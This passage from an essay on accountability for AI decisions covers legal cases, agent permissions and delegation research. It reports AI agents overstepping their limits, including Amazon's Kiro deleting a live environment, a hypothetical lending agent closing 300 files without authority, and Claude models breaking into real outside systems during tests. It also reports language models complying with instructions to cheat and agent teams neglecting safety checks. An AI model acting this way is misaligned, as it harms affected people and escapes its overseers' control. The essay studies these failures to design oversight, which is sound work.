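Most people harmed by an AI system deal with a company and never learn which manager was responsible. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the airline tried to avoid liability altogether. Jake Moffatt booked a flight in November 2022 after their grandmother's death. Law360 Canada's *Court rejects Air Canada’s ‘remarkable’ denial of liability regarding misinformation* reports that the airline's chatbot suggested passengers could apply for a bereavement fare after booking. Staff later told Moffatt that the airline did not allow this. Moffatt claimed $880, and in February 2024 British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, awarded about $650 in damages.

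Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called the submission remarkable. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) explains that the tribunal held the airline responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot. The claim that the chatbot was a legal person was the tribunal's reading of a broader argument that the airline hardly explained, though people often retell the case as if the airline had made that claim itself.

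The tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. According to the law firm Lerners, this meant that the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care and negligently gave misleading information, and that Moffatt relied on it and lost money.

The decision does not bind other courts. Lenczner Slaght (2024) observes that the tribunal apparently had no evidence about the nature of the chatbot or who had designed it. The tribunal therefore did not have to divide responsibility between the airline and a supplier. Moffatt also did not learn who at Air Canada had approved the chatbot or could have corrected it.

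### Workday and the employers who use it

In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley sued the supplier of a recruitment platform and none of the employers that used it. Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and was rejected every time. He applied for one job at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected within an hour, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024).

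US discrimination laws cover employers and "any agent" of an employer. Workday argued that these laws didn't apply to it because it was a software vendor. Judge Rita Lin disagreed at the pleading stage, because Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers delegated their traditional task of rejecting applicants to Workday's software. She saw no basis in the statutes for treating delegation to software differently from delegation to a person.

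She also described a case in which a vendor knowingly sells a tool that screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college, to employers who don't know it does this. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer would have to know what was happening before anyone could sue it for intentional discrimination. If the law didn't cover the vendor, the applicants would apparently have no one to sue for intentional discrimination.

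The case has moved slowly since then. *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) traces the rulings up to 2025. *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* (Bussing, 2026) explains the March 2026 order, and *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, 2026) covers the June one. *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (Mealey's, 2026) reports the July ruling.

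| Date | What the court decided |
|---|---|
| July 2024 | Mobley may argue that Workday acted as the employers' agent. His claims of intentional discrimination fail, as does his argument that Workday is an employment agency |
| May 2025 | The age claim may go ahead provisionally as a nationwide collective action. Workday had processed about 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period |
| July 2025 | The collective also covers AI features from HiredScore, a company Workday bought in 2024 |
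| March 2026 | Job applicants may bring age claims based on unequal outcomes. Claims under California law need more facts |
| June 2026 | The California claims may proceed. An agent answers directly for its own conduct, whether or not its customers are liable |
| July 2026 | Workday may not appeal on the age claim in the middle of the case |

In these rulings, the court has mostly been deciding whether the claims would be valid if the allegations were true. It has not found that Workday was the employers' agent or that its software discriminated. Workday calls the allegations false and says its tools do not make hiring decisions, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). The court could shrink or dissolve the collective once it has seen more evidence.

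If the theory survives, courts will have to separate vendors that take part in decisions from those that only sell tools. Judge Lin's example of a mere tool was a spreadsheet that an employer uses to sort workers by birthdate and remove everyone over 40. Chang proposes drawing the line by how much weight employers give the software's output in practice. If recruiters can reject a recommendation but almost never do, the vendor is an agent. A developer that publishes a model for anyone to download would not be an agent, because no employer has delegated anything to it.

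One difficulty with this argument is that an agent normally works under the control of whoever appointed it, and employers cannot inspect Workday's decision rules. Chang answers that employers keep a right of control because they can switch features off, check the results, overrule a rejection or end the contract. That seems right, but those powers are also good reasons to hold the employers responsible. In the 2024 order, Judge Lin treated the agent's liability as additional to the employer's and stated that employers cannot escape liability by delegating.

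Vendors may object that they cannot afford to answer for every customer's hiring. Chang replies that staffing agencies have been liable as agents for decades without collapsing, and that vendors and customers can divide the cost by contract. The comparison has limits, because a staffing agency does not screen a billion applications with related software, in which one fault could produce claims from applicants to thousands of employers at once. Contracts can also undo the law's effect. If Workday required its more than 10,000 large customers to reimburse it for any damages, it would have less financial reason to fix a fault that only it could see.

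### California's AB 316

California's AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, applies to lawsuits over harm allegedly caused by an AI system. Defendants who developed, modified or used the system may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

The law still lets a defendant dispute that the AI caused the harm, argue that nobody could have foreseen it, or point to someone else's fault. If an applicant sued the lender in California over a wrongful refusal, the lender could not argue that the model had acted on its own, but it could argue that the provider had introduced a faulty update to the model or that it would have refused the applicant anyway.

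AB 316 therefore prevents people from blaming the machine but does not determine which of them is to blame. A developer that can't argue "the AI did it" may still argue about foreseeability, claiming that no reasonable developer would have predicted what the AI did. That may restore part of the old defence, and the argument becomes stronger the less predictable the system is. A court could respond that releasing an unpredictable system without limits was itself careless.

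### The moral crumple zone

When a company cannot blame the software, it may blame the employee closest to the incident, even if that person had limited control over what happened. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares such a person to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. The human operator takes the blame, which protects the technological system and the organisation behind it.

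A death in Tempe, Arizona, fits much of this description. On 18 March 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never correctly identified her as a pedestrian. Uber had designed the system not to brake hard in an emergency and relied on the operator to step in. Uber had also recently cut the operators in each car from two to one.

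Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber in 2019. They charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

Vasquez did have a brake pedal, and the safety board gave her distraction by her phone as the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators as contributing factors, including its failure to deal with people's tendency to stop paying attention to automation that usually works. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family and suspended its tests. But only Vasquez had to answer in a criminal court, although she could not have changed the software or put a second operator in the car.

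### Matching answerability to control

These cases support the rule that people and companies should answer for a decision to the extent that they had the power to make or stop it. They should not be able to pass the blame to people who lacked that power. By this rule, Vasquez should answer for not watching the road, and Uber's managers should answer for the braking design and the number of operators.

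Punishing someone for a result she could not have changed is unfair and does nothing to prevent the next one. She also can't give the forum a useful explanation, because she doesn't know why the people with control chose as they did.

Power here has to mean both real and formal authority. A manager who had the right to stop a decision, and every reason to, cannot avoid answering for it because she never used that right. A supplier whose recommendations are always followed should answer for them even if they count as advice under its contract. Someone with a formal right to object but no access to the figures should answer for less, although if she could have asked for the figures and chose not to, she should answer for that choice.

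#### When provider and deployer both contribute

The rule is hard to apply when two companies' choices combine. Suppose the provider sends the lender a new version of its model in the same month that the committee approves a higher cut-off. Later tests show how large the gap in approval rates would have been under each combination of old or new model and old or new cut-off.

| | Old cut-off | New cut-off |
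|---|---|---|
| **Old version of the model** | 7 points | 9 points |
| **New version of the model** | 9 points | 13 points |

The provider's update and the committee's new cut-off would each have added two points alone, keeping the lender within its ten-point limit. Together they added six. Both the provider and the committee can fairly say that their own change would have been harmless without the other. The extra two points arise only from the combination, so we can't use arithmetic to determine who caused them.

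Asking who could have prevented the problem is more useful. Only the lender knew about both changes before they took effect and could have tested them together, so it should answer to applicants for the whole 13 points. The provider should answer to the lender if it hid a change or misreported its tests. If the lender had no way to inspect or refuse the update, the provider would bear more of the responsibility, but the lender would still have to explain why it signed such a contract.

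The Mills Review expects this problem to grow as companies delegate more actions to AI, because it becomes harder to tell who is responsible. A&O Shearman notes that a firm unable to tell who would bear a loss caused by another company's agent will probably ask a person to confirm each step.

#### Caution and scapegoats

Personal penalties may also make managers too cautious. Suppose a new version of the model would earn the lender $1 million but has a 2 per cent chance of a fault that costs $10 million. The lender's expected gain is $1 million − $200,000 = $800,000. The manager who approves it would receive an extra $1,000 in bonus but would pay an $80,000 fine if the fault occurred. She would expect to lose $600 ($1,000 − $1,600), so she has a financial reason to refuse.

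The reasonable steps test is meant to prevent this, because she would pay only if she had been careless. If good testing and records cut her chance of a fine to 0.2 per cent, the expected fine drops to $160 and approval becomes worthwhile for her. That works only if she can tell in advance what counts as careful, which is the best argument for the clearer guidance that Rundle and the Mills Review want. Some extra caution may also be justified, because the $10 million covers the lender's losses but may not include the applicants'.

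The opposite worry is that a company will name someone expendable. The British regime makes this harder by requiring regulators to approve senior managers before they take up their posts, but it cannot rule out an unfair choice among senior people. Abarca seems to have been the only individual regulators fined over TSB's migration, although a bank's chief executive and board usually have a say in a project of that size. He may still have deserved his fine, since the case against him concerned his own oversight of the supplier. The problem of many hands makes it tempting to stop looking after finding one responsible person.

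### The cut-off, the provider's model and the reviewer's signature

The lender's charter needs a correction under the matching rule. It lets the board's risk committee reduce the chair's bonus over any decision about the cut-off, even though she has only one of the seven votes. If she votes against a change and loses 4–3, she should still have to explain the decision, because the board needs someone it can ask about it. The risk committee should reduce her bonus only for things she controlled, such as her vote or keeping a bad forecast off the agenda. The head of credit risk should answer for the forecast in her proposal. The compliance officer should answer for leaving the cut-off in place once she knew the gap had passed ten points.

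When a lender uses a provider's model, the lender should always answer to applicants, since it chose the model and they have no contract with the provider. It can then pursue the provider under a contract that requires advance notice of updates, test results for each group of applicants, and access to the previous version for a few months. Without the previous version, the lender might have to stop lending if it rejected an update. *Mobley* is about employment law and does not decide whether a credit-scoring company is a lender's agent. But a provider would have trouble arguing that it only sells a tool if it sets the default cut-off and its customers never change it.

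A reviewer who signs a decision should answer for what she could see and change. She is responsible if she refuses an applicant after ignoring a payslip in the file. But if the review manager has told her never to depart from the model's score, the manager should answer for the refusal.

Automatic refusal letters should name the committee's chair as the person responsible for the cut-off, and tell applicants how to ask for a reviewer who can reverse the result. If the lender had its four reviewers sign the letters instead, and the model refused 60,000 people a year, each reviewer would sign 15,000 refusals on top of the 5,000 cases she decides herself. She would have no say in the cut-off and hardly any time to read the files.

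## Setting limits on decisions made by AI agents

Suppose the lender buys an AI agent to prepare its 20,000 borderline applications a year. The agent reads each file, asks the applicant for any missing documents and writes a summary for the reviewer. To get it working quickly, an engineer lets it use the review manager's login.

The login the agent uses allows much more than the job requires, including closing files, reopening refusals and refunding application fees. One Monday the review manager tells the agent to clear the backlog by Friday, and it closes 300 files as "withdrawn" because the applicants have not replied. The lender's software accepted all of these changes. But nobody at the lender had decided that applicants should lose a loan for replying slowly, and under the decision record only the reviewer who receives a case may decide it.

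### Permission and authority

An agent has permission to do whatever a system's credentials and settings let it do, but it has authority to do only what someone entitled to decide has allowed. The agent had permission to close the files but no authority to do so.

| | The lender has allowed it | The lender has not allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| **The login permits it** | Asking an applicant for a payslip | Closing a file because the applicant has not replied |
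| **The login blocks it** | Reading a bank statement kept in another system | Changing the cut-off |

When an agent has too little permission, work stops and somebody complains. Too much permission is harder to notice because nothing goes wrong until the agent uses the extra permission.

Employees' system permissions also often exceed their authority. The review manager can probably open her neighbour's file, but she knows the rules and could lose her job for breaking them. The threat of dismissal doesn't deter an agent, and it can use a permission hundreds of times in a morning, even one she had forgotten about.

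The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), uses "authority" differently, as another name for the range of actions that an agent's tools and permissions allow. But it also lists "unauthorised actions" as a risk, such as when an agent acts without seeking an approval that company policy requires. The framework therefore also recognises the gap between what an agent is able to do and what it is authorised to do.

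### The Kiro outage at Amazon

In mid-December 2025 a customer-facing system at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, went down for 13 hours. According to The Decoder, four people told the Financial Times that engineers had allowed Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, to make certain changes, and that Kiro's solution was to "delete and recreate the environment". In February 2026 an Amazon spokesperson confirmed to Reuters that the outage had happened.

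Amazon disputed the explanation and blamed user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls". It said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. The Stack reports that the engineer's role had "broader permissions than expected". Amazon also described the damage as small, saying that the outage affected one service, which helps customers track their cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer contacted the company about it.

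Amazon called it a "coincidence" that AI tools were involved. Gizmodo replied that a person could have made the same error, but an AI agent did. Both explanations can be right. Kiro presumably could not have deleted the environment with the narrower role Amazon had intended. But an engineer given the wider role by mistake might never have thought to delete a live system to fix a fault, so the excess permission might have done no harm for years.

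Amazon normally required two people to approve Kiro's changes, according to Briefly's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake*, but the agent was working with its operator's permissions. The rule seems to have covered only the usual way of making changes, and the engineer's access gave Kiro another. The published accounts do not establish whether anyone approved the deletion itself. A senior employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention". If so, they let it choose the method, probably without considering that it could choose deletion.

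Reports of a second incident are harder to assess. Employees told the Financial Times that another Amazon tool had also caused an outage, but Amazon called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". A later Financial Times article, *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, reports Amazon's position that the second incident did not affect a "customer facing AWS service". Amazon's two statements are compatible if the problem was on an internal system.

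After the December outage, Amazon introduced "mandatory peer review for production access", meaning access to the live systems that customers use. The Stack points out that Amazon did not specify who counts as a peer, or whether the rule covers access by an agent. If a colleague approves an engineer's access in the morning, an agent could use that access to delete something in the afternoon without anyone reviewing the deletion.

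### Tests that reached real systems

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed several cases in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic also faulted the models for discounting evidence that their surroundings were real.

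The testers had stated a limit, but whoever configured the network had accidentally set a much looser one, which determined what the models could reach. The owners of the outside systems had also set limits, and nobody had asked their permission. Even if the testers had knowingly approved the attacks, they could not have authorised them, because a company can delegate only the authority it has. Similarly, the lender cannot authorise its agent to log in to an applicant's bank account unless the applicant agrees.

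### Six ways to limit an agent

Singapore launched its framework for agentic AI in January 2026 (MDDI, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026), and IMDA revised it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. The framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*.

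The framework separates an agent's action-space (what it can do) from its autonomy (how far it can choose its own steps). A company can restrict either one. It can give an agent access to every file but require it to ask before each step, or let it work on its own with access to almost nothing.

The lender could combine six limits.

| Limit | Setting for the lender's agent |
|---|---|
| Scope | It may read borderline files, request documents and write summaries. It cannot close a file or change a result |
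| Ceiling | It may refund a $50 application fee that the lender charged by mistake, up to $1,000 a day in total |
| Reversibility | The system keeps the earlier version of everything the agent edits |
| Human approval | A reviewer must approve any message that sets an applicant a final deadline |
| Expiry | Its access ends after 90 days unless the owner renews it |
| Named owner | The review manager answers for its instructions and can switch it off |

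#### Scope and ceilings

The agent needs its own login. If it uses the review manager's login, it has all her permissions, and the 300 files it closes are recorded under her name. In a case study on OpenClaw, an open-source agent, IMDA recommends dedicated credentials and several agents with narrow jobs instead of one "all-powerful" agent. It also advises companies to enforce human approval through the system where they can, because an agent may bypass or "forget" an instruction in its prompt. Before launch, the lender's engineer should tell the agent to close a test file and check that the system refuses.

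Limits work better in combination. If a fault made the agent refund every new applicant, it would cost $40,000 a working day with access to all 800 applications, $4,000 with access to only the 80 borderline ones, and $1,000 with the daily ceiling. A limit of $50 on each refund would not reduce these losses, because each mistaken refund would be $50.

An agent may also be able to start other agents. The lender should give those agents no more access than the first one has, and count their refunds towards the same ceiling. Otherwise ten agents could together refund $10,000 a day without any of them exceeding its own limit.

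#### Reversibility and approval

IMDA advises companies to require human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions, since people cannot watch everything an agent does. If the lender's agent took 12 steps on each of 20,000 files and a person spent 30 seconds approving each step, the approvals would take 2,000 hours a year. Requiring approval for only one step in 20 would cut this to 100 hours.

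Dayos, a Singapore automation company, sorted its own IT requests by scoring each type on how much harm a mistake would do, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

| Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, access requests | Complete them once the user confirms, with later audits of a sample |
| 30% | Failed connections between systems | Diagnose the fault and propose a fix, which an engineer must approve |
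| 10% | Security changes, changes to permissions | Nothing |

IMDA's account reports that the change saved $121,000 a year in licence costs, but it gives no error rates, and Dayos sells the platform behind the agent. In the first tier, the user who confirms the agent's proposal is also the person who made the request, which is a poor check on a request for access. Dayos treats such requests as fully reversible, but someone whose access is withdrawn still knows what they have read.

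An engineer could reopen all 300 of the lender's closed files in a minute, but an applicant who thought she had lost her loan might already have borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate. The lender should therefore judge reversibility by the effect on the applicant as well as by what the software can undo.

#### Expiry and ownership

Setting an expiry date for an agent's access is simpler than setting one for a cut-off, because it needs no default. If nobody renews the access, the reviewers can go back to preparing files themselves. Expiry also helps with what IMDA calls agent sprawl, in which agents multiply across a company without central management, because forgotten agents lose their access.

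An agent's owner has to be a person, because an agent can't be held accountable and, in California, AB 316 stops the company from blaming the agent. Ownership becomes harder when two agents have conflicting goals. IMDA gives the example of a customer support agent that offers refunds to settle complaints quickly while a revenue protection agent blocks large refunds. If the agents have different owners, the company needs someone senior to both who can decide which goal comes first.

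### A rule for adjusting how much to delegate

The ceiling of $1,000 a day stays the same until someone changes it. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, the June 2026 paper that treats delegation as a quantity to optimise, proposes a rule that adjusts as evidence arrives. The organisation blends the AI's recommendation with one from a reference method that it has already validated:

final recommendation = weight × AI's recommendation + (1 − weight) × reference recommendation

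If the AI recommends lending an applicant $10,000 and the lender's established method gives $6,000, a weight of 0.5 on the AI's recommendation produces a loan of $8,000. At a weight of 0, the lender uses only its established method, and at a weight of 1, it uses only the AI's recommendation.

The weight depends partly on a measure called Belief-at-Risk:

Belief-at-Risk = uncertainty × (1 + shift in beliefs) × expected loss

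Uncertainty runs from 0, when the organisation is sure what conditions it faces, to 1, when every possibility seems equally likely. The shift measures how far its beliefs have moved since the last decision. The expected loss averages the harm under each possibility. The organisation uses a Bayesian approach, updating its beliefs by combining its earlier beliefs with the new evidence.

Suppose the lender considers two possibilities, normal credit conditions with a loss of 1 and worsening conditions with a loss of 5. Last month it put the chance of worsening conditions at 10 per cent. The table compares a month in which that estimate stays at 10 per cent with one in which it jumps to 30 per cent.

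| | Steady month | Unsettled month |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that conditions are worsening | 10% | 30% |
| Uncertainty | 0.47 | 0.88 |
| Shift in beliefs | 0 | 0.15 |
| Expected loss | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| Belief-at-Risk | 0.66 | 2.24 |
| Best weight | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Amount lent | $8,000 | $7,000 |

The lender scores each possible weight and chooses the one with the highest score. A simplified version of the paper's formula adds 3 times the weight for using the AI's information, then subtracts the weight times Belief-at-Risk and, for departing from the lender's established method, 2 times the square of the weight. In the steady month, a weight of 0.5 scores 1.5 − 0.33 − 0.5 = 0.67, slightly more than the 0.63 for a weight of 0.75. In the unsettled month, a weight of 0.5 scores −0.12, and the best choice is 0.25, which scores 0.07. The full rule also accounts for operational risk, the cost of intervening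 and the effect of today's choice on later ones.

The AI's stated confidence does not change the weight unless the underlying evidence changes too. This is useful because a model can be wrong even when its stated confidence is high.

However, Belief-at-Risk can be low even when the lender is almost certain that conditions are worsening. If the lender were 99 per cent sure of this and had been just as sure last month, uncertainty would be close to zero and Belief-at-Risk would be only 0.40, lower than in the steady month. The lender's caution would then depend on the rule's separate penalty for operational risk. The paper allows for other formulas, but the lender would need to test any replacement against bad times that it could see coming.

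The paper tested the rule mainly in simulated financial markets, against five simpler rules such as a fixed weight or a confidence threshold. Over 100 simulations for each of four kinds of AI, it had the best governance score when the AI was unstable, improving or good. When the AI was persistently poor, a rule that switched quickly back to the reference method did slightly better. The comparison somewhat favours the new rule, because the score penalises relying on AI when risk is high, and the rule is designed to avoid that. On investment returns relative to risk, the new rule and the confidence threshold tied in average rank.

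In another set of 500 simulations, an AI failed partway through. For investors who followed it completely, the worst fall averaged about 35 per cent, compared with 12.5 per cent under the rule and 12 per cent under the reference method alone. When the AI was perfect, the rule earned 6.1 per cent a year, less than the 8.9 per cent earned by following the AI alone. The paper also tested the rule on historical market data with stored AI outputs, but not on a live system.

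Blending works better for amounts of money than for most of what agents do. The lender can lend $7,000 as a compromise, but its agent can't partly close a file. For yes-or-no actions, the lender could use Belief-at-Risk to determine when the agent has to ask a person. Someone would still have to set the penalties. A higher penalty on Belief-at-Risk gives the AI less influence over every later decision, so whoever sets it holds much of the decision authority. The lender should name that person in its decision record.

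### Vague goals and dishonest results

"Clear the backlog by Friday" gave the lender's agent a goal but didn't specify a method. The review manager meant no harm, but someone who wants a dishonest result can also use a vague goal to get it without asking for it.

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants. In the main task, people rolled a die and could earn more money by reporting a higher number than they rolled. Some reported the rolls themselves and others delegated the reporting to a machine. Honesty varied greatly with the form of delegation.

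| How people reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| They reported the numbers themselves | About 95% |
| They wrote a rule for what the machine should report after each roll | About 75% |
| They set the machine a goal somewhere between accuracy and profit | 12–16% |

Participants who gave the AI agent rules had to write something like "if the roll is 2, report 6" in order to cheat. Those who gave it a goal only had to turn a dial towards profit. People cheated more when they could leave the lie unstated, whether they had chosen to delegate or the experimenters had required it.

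In a study by Köbis and colleagues, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for human agents and language models. When the instructions called for cheating, the human agents often refused to cheat fully, even though refusing could cost them money, while the language models usually complied. A specific ban on misreporting reduced the models' cheating more than a general reminder about ethics, but did not always stop it. Newer models may refuse more often.

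The percentages probably do not apply to the lender, because a die roll for small stakes has no obvious victim and a bank employee who falsifies a file risks her career. The difference between rules and goals is still a reason to give agents specific instructions. An agent told to "ask for a missing payslip twice, a week apart, then pass the file to a reviewer" has less discretion than one told to "clear the backlog", and its manager can less easily claim later that she had no idea what it would do.

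### Responsibility in teams of agents

A large task may need several agents, and a team can behave worse than a single agent. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on tasks where safety conflicted with a business target. In one task, the agents had to build software that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and missing a case was fatal.

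The agents' targets were to catch at least 95 per cent of sepsis cases and to keep the average cost at or below $1,000, but they could not meet both. Of the 100 patients in the test group, 28 had sepsis, so the agents had to treat at least 27 people to meet the first target. Even if they discharged everyone else, the average cost would be $1,445. The experiment therefore measured which target the agents gave up.

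The single agent received the whole task. In the team, a manager agent divided the work among eight coding agents that could not message one another. Srinivasan and colleagues ran most versions about 30 times on each of five Claude models.

| Model | Change in share of sepsis cases caught, team compared with single agent |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | −59 percentage points |
| Opus 4.7 | −36 |
| Opus 4.6 | −35 |
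| Opus 4.1 | −5 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | −1 |

For Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the gap was 16 or 17 more missed cases among the 28. But capability did not consistently predict the gap. When the agents had to build a news recommender that avoided misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. A company therefore cannot test one agent and assume that a team of the same agents will be as safe.

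The researchers attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, less likely to discover that it missed patients, and less likely to try to fix the fault when they found it. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84 per cent of the gap. Another AI model labelled the behaviours from the transcripts, so the figure depends on how accurately it did so. Diffusion of responsibility explained the recommender results less well.

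Several remedies did not reliably help, including having agents review each other's work, telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system, and telling coders to report concerns to the manager. Naming one coder as safety lead, with the power to change any file, worked better. Across the models, this raised the share of cases caught by about 26 percentage points over the ordinary team. Adding a written safety specification raised it by about 32 points and worked most consistently.

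The finding resembles the case for naming one owner in a company, although agents are not employees and the study covered only Claude models. The safety lead had a specific duty and the power to act on it. When eight coders shared responsibility for everything, each had that duty too, but could assume that another would deal with the problem. In a separate test on consulting proposals, an ethics lead outside the normal chain of command also helped. The lender could use a safety lead in a team of agents, but the review manager would still answer for what the team did.

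### The November 2026 dispute

In November 2026, the leading AI companies began to argue publicly about how much people should eventually hand over to AI. Madison Mills (2026) reported for Axios, in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, that some Anthropic employees believed humanity would, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems.

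The argument for letting AI make some decisions is that it may get better results. If self-driving cars kill fewer people than human drivers do, insisting on human drivers means more deaths, and the same reasoning might apply to medicine or disaster prevention. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said in February that in safety-critical cases "we really want to turn it over" to AI. He also said there are "many cases where we do want to stay in charge", even if people make worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that Amodei has often advocated human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

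Leaders of rival companies objected to handing society over to AI. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept such a "handover". Sam Altman of OpenAI called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, argued in a lecture that much of the industry expects AI to take over running companies and governments because it seems inevitable, not because people agree that it is good (The Harvard Crimson, 2026, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*). Ball published the lecture as an essay, *The Silent Consensus* (2026), and noted that the views were his own and not necessarily OpenAI's.

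Amodei replied that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He said he opposes AI governing society but often favours AI completing a task, such as driving a car or designing a drug. He wrote that AI should stay subject to democratic processes and that it may make sense to slow or stop some uses, including AI that develops more powerful AI without enough human supervision. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, also reports his complaint that rivals repeat slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*, reports that Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with that criticism. Axios stood by its report, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will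 to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei had not addressed his earlier remarks.

On 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman argued for limiting superintelligence in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title, quotes its two principles: "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, and proof of sufficient safeguards before progress past each capability threshold. Downes, who writes about technology and education, thought this amounted to no limits at all. That seems too harsh, since a developer that could not prove its safeguards would have to wait. But the principles, as he quotes them, don't specify who would set the limits or judge the proof, and a developer that did both for itself could always move on.

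These positions are closer than the argument made them sound. All the leaders who spoke publicly want people to stay in charge of society, and their companies all sell or build systems that take over more work. Amodei's distinction between doing tasks and governing is hard to apply because enough tasks together can amount to governing. Deciding one loan is a task, but a system that decided every loan in a country and adjusted its own cut-offs would set much of that country's credit policy, even if nobody had voted to hand it over.

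One test of the difference is whether people can still take the decision back. The lender's review manager can switch off her agent today, and the reviewers will prepare the files themselves. If the lender stops hiring people who know how to do that, in a few years she will still have the right to switch it off, but nobody will be able to prepare the files.

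## Checking that the named person really decides

The right to switch off an agent is of little use if nobody else can do its work. Other rights in the decision record can also lose their practical effect. For example, a reviewer may have the right to decide every borderline loan but still follow the scoring model's recommendation every time.

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) defines formal authority as the right to decide and real authority as effective control over decisions. In its examples from ordinary companies, shareholders have limited control over the board, top executives may dominate it, and those executives often rubber-stamp what the divisions propose. A decision record shows only who has formal authority, so the lender has to find out separately who has real authority.

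### How an adviser comes to decide

In Aghion and Tirole's theory, a boss can always overrule her subordinate. Each of them tries to find out which of several projects would suit them best. The boss succeeds with probability E and the subordinate with probability e. If the boss succeeds, she picks the project she prefers. If only the subordinate succeeds, the boss accepts his proposal, because picking a project without knowing which is good could turn out much worse. If neither succeeds, they do nothing.

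The subordinate's proposal therefore prevails in a fraction (1 − E) × e of cases. Rubber-stamping is a sensible response to knowing too little, so telling the boss to be more conscientious won't help much unless she also gets the time and information to form a view.

At the lender, the reviewer is the boss and the scoring model is the adviser. The model produces a recommendation for every file, so e = 1. The theory also has a number for how well the adviser's favourite option serves the boss, where 1 means perfectly. The last two columns of the table use that number to show decision quality as a share of the best possible result.

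| Chance that the reviewer forms her own view (E) | Cases the model effectively decides | Result if its advice is worth 0.9 | Result if its advice is worth 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 20% | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0.93 | 0.72 |

When E falls from 0.8 to 0.3, the model's real authority rises from 0.2 to 0.7. The lender loses little from this if the model's advice is good, but a lot if it is poor. In the theory, the boss knows how good the advice is and checks less when it is better, but a real reviewer has to guess how good it is. If the model does well on most files but badly on those of people with short credit histories, she may check less because most of its advice is good, and miss the errors in those files.

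When a reviewer agrees with the model, the file looks the same afterwards whether she studied it and made the decision herself or left the decision to the model because she hadn't studied it. This makes real authority hard to measure.

Aghion and Tirole identify several conditions that shift real authority to subordinates, including when a boss has too many people to supervise or a decision cannot wait. They think this shift also has a benefit, because a subordinate who expects less interference has more reason to look for good projects. They conclude that the best-run organisations keep their bosses somewhat overloaded. The benefit mostly disappears when the adviser is software, since the lender's scoring model does not get better when its reviewer is too busy to read the file.

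### Why a better AI can make people less careful

*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) adapts the theory to a person and an AI working on the same decision. The AI finds the best option for the organisation with some known probability. The person chooses how much effort to put into studying the options. The more often the AI succeeds, the less difference her effort makes, so she puts in less. Athey and colleagues call this the temptation to "fall asleep at the wheel".

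Giving the person the final say reduces the problem but does not remove it if she finds the AI's choice an acceptable fallback. The table uses one of the paper's simple cost formulas. It assumes that the person has the final say and that each side's favorite option is worth 0.9 to the other.

| How often the AI finds the best option | How often the person finds her preferred option | Result for the organisation |
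|---|---|---|
| No AI | 100% | 0.90 |
| 50% | 55% | 0.72 |
| 80% | 28% | 0.83 |
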